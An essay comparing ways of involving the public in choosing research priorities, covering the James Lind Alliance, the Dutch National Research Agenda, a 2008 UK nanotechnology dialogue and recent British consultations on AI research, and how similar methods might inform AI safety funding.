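In 2000, Tallon and colleagues compared published research on osteoarthritis of the knee with what patients and clinicians wanted to know. Most of the studies tested drugs, but patients and clinicians had little enthusiasm for more drug trials and wanted better evidence on physiotherapy, surgery and ways of coping with pain. This mismatch helped prompt the James Lind Alliance, a British non-profit initiative that began in 2004, according to *Commentary on Patient Advocacy and Research Priorities in Olfactory and Gustatory Disorders*. Its partnerships help patients, carers and clinicians agree on which questions about a condition researchers should answer next. *Overarching Priorities for Health and Care Research in the United Kingdom* reports that each partnership must find its own non-commercial funding.

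*Patients’, clinicians’ and the research communities’ priorities for treatment research* (Crowe, Fenton and colleagues, 2015) describes how a partnership works. The partnership first asks people in a survey what they would like research to find out about, say, asthma. An information specialist usually merges similar answers and checks them against systematic reviews, which gather the results of earlier studies. The partnership drops any question that a review from the past three years has settled. Patients, carers and clinicians then vote online to produce a shortlist of up to 30 questions. At a final workshop, small groups rank the shortlist in up to three rounds. Facilitators reshuffle the groups at least once and combine their rankings after each round, until the whole meeting agrees on a top ten.

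Participants rely more on their own experience than on teaching, although patients and clinicians can learn a good deal from each other in the workshop. The process does not require anyone to estimate a study's cost or chance of success. The check against earlier reviews shows only that a question is still open.

Crowe and colleagues compared the priorities of the first 14 partnerships with random samples of clinical trials that recruited patients in the UK and were on a public register between 2003 and 2012. The table gives each treatment type's share of all the treatments mentioned, including a correction they published six months later.

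| Type of treatment | Partnerships' priorities | Non-commercial trials | Commercial trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs, vaccines and biologicals | 18% | 37% | 86% |
| Surgery, radiotherapy, devices and diagnosis | 23% | 31% | 11% |
| Exercise, psychological therapy, education, diet, social care and others | 59% | 32% | 3% |

The gap is large, but the partnerships covered only 14 conditions, including tinnitus and pressure ulcers, while the trials weren't limited to these. If drugs are more promising for cancer than for tinnitus, some of the gap reflects the choice of conditions. Iain Chalmers, a co-author, also helped found the Alliance.

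*Assessing the extent to which current clinical research is consistent* looked only at kidney disease, so it avoids the problem of mixing conditions. It found that only about 20% of clinical research on patients on or nearing dialysis addressed those patients' top ten priorities. Nobody knows what the right share would be, since questions outside the top ten can matter too. But it is harder to defend giving virtually no attention to four of the ten priorities, as this research did.

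Both studies measure how far research differs from what patients want, but neither measures whether a partnership changes the research. Most of the evidence for such change comes from individual cases. After the asthma partnership, a funder paid for a randomized trial of breathing exercises. Stephen Holgate, who chaired the UK Respiratory Research Collaborative, said that without the partnership the subject "would never have been identified" as one with so much enthusiastic support. Some charities that took part in partnerships also later commissioned research on the priorities, but Crowe and colleagues report that some partnerships had more success than others.

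How useful a top ten is probably depends on how the funder works. In an earlier study of British trials from 1980 to 2002, Chalmers and colleagues found that funders who waited for researchers' proposals mainly paid for drug trials, mostly on cancer and heart disease. Health departments that chose the topics and then invited proposals covered a much wider range of treatments and illnesses. A top ten is more useful to funders that work like these departments, because they already have to choose topics.

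The Alliance also differs from Kitcher's ideal in whom it includes. Durán and Pirtle contrast his ideal, which represents all of society, with Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz's "post-normal science", which includes people with a direct stake, such as AIDS patients and their families. The Alliance is closer to post-normal science. Its partnerships can tell a funder which questions about eczema matter most to people who live with it or treat it, but not whether eczema research should get more money than stroke research.

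### Eleven thousand questions in the Netherlands

In 2015, the Dutch National Research Agenda let anyone in the Netherlands submit a question on any subject for science to answer. The questions ranged from whether a basic income is viable to whether the universe is a computer, according to the consultancy Technopolis Group.

*Excellentie door verbinding* (Baele, Van der Meer and colleagues, 2022) evaluated the resulting program for NWO, the research council that runs it. The table shows what happened to the questions from submission to funding, with later details from Cursor's *Dutch Research Agenda distributes €93 million* and NWO's *Onderzoek op Routes door Consortia 2025* (2025).

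| Stage | What happened | Who had most control |
|---|---|---|
| Submission, 2015 | 11,700 questions, about half from the general public and half from scientists | Anyone who wrote in |
| Grouping | 140 broad questions under 25 themes, called routes | Experts working for a coalition of universities, research bodies and employers |
| Trial grants, 2017 | Eight projects of up to €2.5 million each | NWO |
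| First open call, 2018 | 17 projects, which did not have to start from the agenda's questions | Applicants, reviewers and NWO |
| Second open call, 2019 | 21 projects, for €93 million | Applicants, reviewers and NWO |
| Call of 2025 | 12 themes, with at most one project each | Route networks for the themes, reviewers and NWO for the projects |

The public lost most of its influence when the experts grouped the questions. Technopolis Group complains that the coalition clustered the questions without choosing among them. One of the 140 questions is why biodiversity is important and how to preserve it, which could justify almost any project on nature. There was also too little money for so many subjects. The ministry set aside an average of €90 million a year from 2018 to 2020, which would have been about €640,000 a year per question if NWO had divided it evenly.

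Choosing the projects weakened the connection further. Most of the route networks, which had turned the questions into research plans, told the evaluators that they saw little or no link between those plans and the funded projects. Applicants reported that proposals closely matching a route's plan were regularly rejected. Reviewers were supposed to give equal weight to the quality of the research, the team and the proposal's fit with the program, but several people told the evaluators that traditional scientific excellence counted for more. Baele and colleagues concluded that academics mainly determined the direction of the research. By the end of 2021 the program had given €200 million to 190 projects, and Technopolis Group found that most of the questions had received no attention.

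Government ministries had more influence than the public. In another part of the program, they proposed topics and usually paid half the cost. Baele and colleagues found a stronger link there between what the ministries asked for and what researchers studied. Agreeing on a topic and selecting the projects could take up to two years, and priorities sometimes changed in the meantime. But a ministry that was paying half the cost could keep negotiating until the topic suited it, while citizens who sent in questions in 2015 had no further say.

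The agenda did change who takes part in research. Nearly 900 of the more than 1,600 organizations in its projects were public bodies or groups such as patient associations and museums, according to the Dutch Ministry of Education, Culture and Science's *Wetenschapsbudget* (2022). In the same document, the minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, welcomed the evaluators' advice to give society more influence over the topics.

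The 2025 call is more specific. Its themes include safe, reusable materials for children's toys, clean water for drinking and for nature, and political polarization in a digital age. Each theme could receive up to €6.75 million, and NWO later raised the ceiling for the whole call from €81 million to €87 million. This approach ties funding much more closely to the agenda. But the route networks nominated the themes, and every lead applicant had to be a researcher, so the reform gave more power to the networks than to the people who had sent in questions.

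### Six uses of nanotechnology

Before 2008, British organizers had consulted the public about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. Participants liked the prospect of better medicine and cleaner energy and worried about safety and who would be in control, but it was often unclear how anyone would use their views. In 2008 the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) linked a public dialogue to a decision about how to focus £15 million for research on nanotechnology in healthcare on one or two areas.

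*Public Engagement and Nanotechnology*, an account on Soft Machines by the physicist Richard Jones, who advised the council, describes the workshops. London, Sheffield, Glasgow and Swansea each had a group of 22 people that met twice, for about 88 participants in all. The organizers aimed for demographic balance. Participants read material that an expert committee had approved, and scientists and social scientists attended every workshop. Council staff also came, which many participants took as a sign that the council was serious.

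Researchers, doctors and companies had already helped to identify six possible areas for the funding, so participants could concentrate on which areas they wanted and why, without having to work out what was technically possible. Richard Jones (2008), in *Connecting public dialogue with policy in nanomedicine*, reports that participants ranked early diagnosis first and better-targeted drugs second. They had the greatest misgivings about "theranostics", devices that would both diagnose a condition and release the treatment automatically. They wanted technology that gave people more control over their health, and they thought such a device would take control away.

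A team of about a dozen experts made the final recommendation and chose the public's top two areas. Corbyn (2008), in *Nanotech research funding halted by a thumbs-down from the public*, presented this as a public veto on some kinds of research. Liam Blackwell, the council's senior manager for nanotechnology, objected that the dialogue had helped set the scope of a single call, alongside advice from researchers and users, and that the council still accepted proposals in every area of nanotechnology.

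The experts might have chosen the same two areas without the dialogue, but nobody recorded what they would have recommended. Still, Jones told Corbyn that scientists had been "really excited" by theranostics, and that the public had given the council something to think about "which was not obvious". That suggests some influence, though Jones sat on the dialogue's steering committee and had reason to think well of it. The council also promised to tell applicants and reviewers about the participants' hopes and concerns. Jack Stilgoe of the think tank Demos said the real test would come later, when people could see whether the projects looked any different.

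### Consulting citizens about AI research

Three British exercises in 2025 and 2026 came close to asking citizens which AI research to fund, but none gave them authority over a research budget.

| Exercise | Who took part | What organizers asked of them | Influence on funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Voices in AI | Six members of the public | Advise an £850,000 research program | Helped to shape calls for grants and funding decisions |
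| ai@cam dialogue | Almost 100 Cambridgeshire residents | Write principles for AI in local government, then examine six projects | None on the choice of projects, which already had funding |
| DARE UK pilot | Members of the public | Discuss AI trained on sensitive data | None; the results feed into a larger dialogue |

The Public Voices panel had the most influence. Connected by Data's *AI Funders Conference* (2026) describes regular meetings, mostly online, at which the six members offered "challenge and advice". They also influenced the design of surveys and helped present the findings to members of Parliament. In Connected by Data's *Beyond Tech Experts* (2025), the panel described its members as "experts in our own lives" rather than technology experts. However, the program's subject was settled before they could advise on it. Public Voices in AI's *How to build the AI-enabled society*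 explains that the program's purpose was to study what the public thinks about AI and how to include those views. The panel could help decide how to do that research well, but not whether the money would be better spent on testing models for deception.

The Cambridgeshire residents met in two phases between November 2025 and May 2026. According to ai@cam (2026), the University of Cambridge's AI initiative, their discussions informed the six projects as they developed and contributed to an ethical framework for local government. Advice at that stage may improve a project, but it comes too late to change which projects are chosen.

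DARE UK's *A pilot public dialogue* (2026) reports that the organizers wanted to discuss AI that researchers train on sensitive data, but the conversation kept drifting to ChatGPT and similar products, which the organizers blamed on news coverage. A panel on AI safety research would probably have the same difficulty, because most people know AI from chatbots and much of the research concerns systems that few people have seen. DARE UK planned a larger dialogue across the UK during 2026 to produce guidance on developing and using AI trained on sensitive data.

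Meta and other companies consulted many more people in their forums with Stanford, but asked them about products rather than research topics. The Citizens' Track on AI is campaigning for citizens' assemblies to have a role in international AI governance, which could influence the rules for AI without affecting any research budget.

These exercises are also small beside public spending on AI research. The British government announced £1.6 billion for AI through its main research funder by the end of the decade (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*, 2026). That is nearly 1,900 times the budget the six panel members advised on.

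### Cost, capture and small numbers

Richard Jones called the nanotechnology dialogue expensive and time-consuming, and did not expect the council to hold one for every decision. The cost matters less when more funding is at stake. A £150,000 dialogue would use up 1% of a £15 million call but would make no sense for a single small grant. A dialogue is also more useful if the funder records people's reasons. The participants' wish for control could guide later decisions about other medical devices without another round of workshops.

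Critics also worry that organizers will steer the public towards the answer they want. Experts had plenty of opportunity to do this in the nanotechnology dialogue, since they supplied the options, approved the reading material and made the final recommendation. But participants disliked an idea that excited scientists, and the council left it out of the call, which is some evidence against manipulation. The Dutch agenda had a bigger problem with capture. Critics suspected scientists of submitting questions about their own fields to attract money, and academics then dominated the choice of projects. Most of their influence came after the public had finished contributing, when few people outside research were watching. To prevent this, organizers could bring back some of the original participants to check the list of winning projects.

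Small groups can easily leave out people with relevant experience. If a tenth of the population had lost work to automation, a randomly chosen panel of six would have a 53% chance of including none of them. With 21 people the chance would be 11%, and with 88 it would be almost zero. Twenty-one people attended a one-day workshop on health research that another British research council held in 2012 (Rowe, 2022, *Evaluation of a BBSRC Public Dialogue on Health*). Organizers can select participants to balance age, sex and income, but they may still miss people whose experiences they haven't thought to ask about.

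Even a citizens' panel of 88 people can't speak for a country, and some critics say it shouldn't try. In Britain, the science minister answers to Parliament for the research budget, while panel members answer to nobody. This is a good argument against letting a small panel bind the government on its own authority, but a weak one against letting it give advice or use a limited power granted by Parliament.

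Of the three exercises, only the Dutch agenda fits the complaint that people's wishes are too vague to fund. One James Lind partnership's top ten included the question of which treatments might reduce weight gain in schizophrenia, which is specific enough for a funder to invite proposals. The nanotechnology participants chose among six named areas. Many of the original Dutch questions were clear enough, but the experts made them vague by merging thousands of them. Organizers can avoid this by having participants rank a shortlist, as the Alliance does, instead of trying to include every suggestion.

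There is much less evidence on whether public participation leads to better research. UKRI's *Priorities for public insight in research and innovation policy* says that the policymakers and funders who take part in its dialogues are "almost universally convinced" of the benefits. They chose to hold a dialogue, so their approval is not surprising. Jones wrote more cautiously in 2008 that the idea still needed testing. Pamuk argues that citizens can't make sound judgments about research spending without evidence of what past spending achieved. The Dutch evaluation supplied some of that evidence and led to changes in the program. A stronger test would divide a budget in two, let a public panel choose the topics for one half and experts for the other, and compare the results after ten years.

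### From illness to AI

Patients know things about their illness that specialists may overlook, such as which symptoms make it hard to keep a job. Many people have similar knowledge of how AI already affects them. A partnership on AI in hiring could bring together job applicants, recruiters and the engineers who build screening software to rank the questions they most want researchers to answer. It would have to check for existing answers more often than the Alliance does, because a three-year-old review of AI systems may describe models that nobody uses any more.

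Nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe, so no citizens can contribute first-hand knowledge of one. If a funder used the Alliance's method to set a whole safety budget, participants would probably favor research on harms they had experienced, such as unfair decisions and fraud. That research is worthwhile, but the method would tend to neglect dangers that people had only heard about, even if those were much worse.

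The nanotechnology dialogue is a better model for that kind of research. Participants didn't need experience of theranostics to say they didn't want a device making decisions about their treatment. Citizens could likewise say how much control they would give up to an AI system for faster medical progress, or which kinds of disaster they would pay most to avoid. Jones noted in 2008 that the same concern about control might arise with autonomous cars.

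But the nanotechnology participants could assume that the six areas were worth considering. An AI committee would leave loss of control off the list if its members thought it was science fiction, and might fill the list with it if they thought little else mattered. One remedy would be to let rival groups of experts each nominate some of the options.

The public's choices were also limited in all three exercises. The nanotechnology participants chose among uses of one technology, with the total funding already fixed, and each James Lind partnership stays within its own subject. The Dutch agenda covered all of science but never asked the public to take money from one field and give it to another. A research council could copy the nanotechnology dialogue fairly easily by asking citizens to choose between six kinds of AI safety research. None of the three exercises is a precedent for asking citizens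 how much money to move from capabilities research to safety research. Most of that money belongs to companies, which had no part in any of these decisions.
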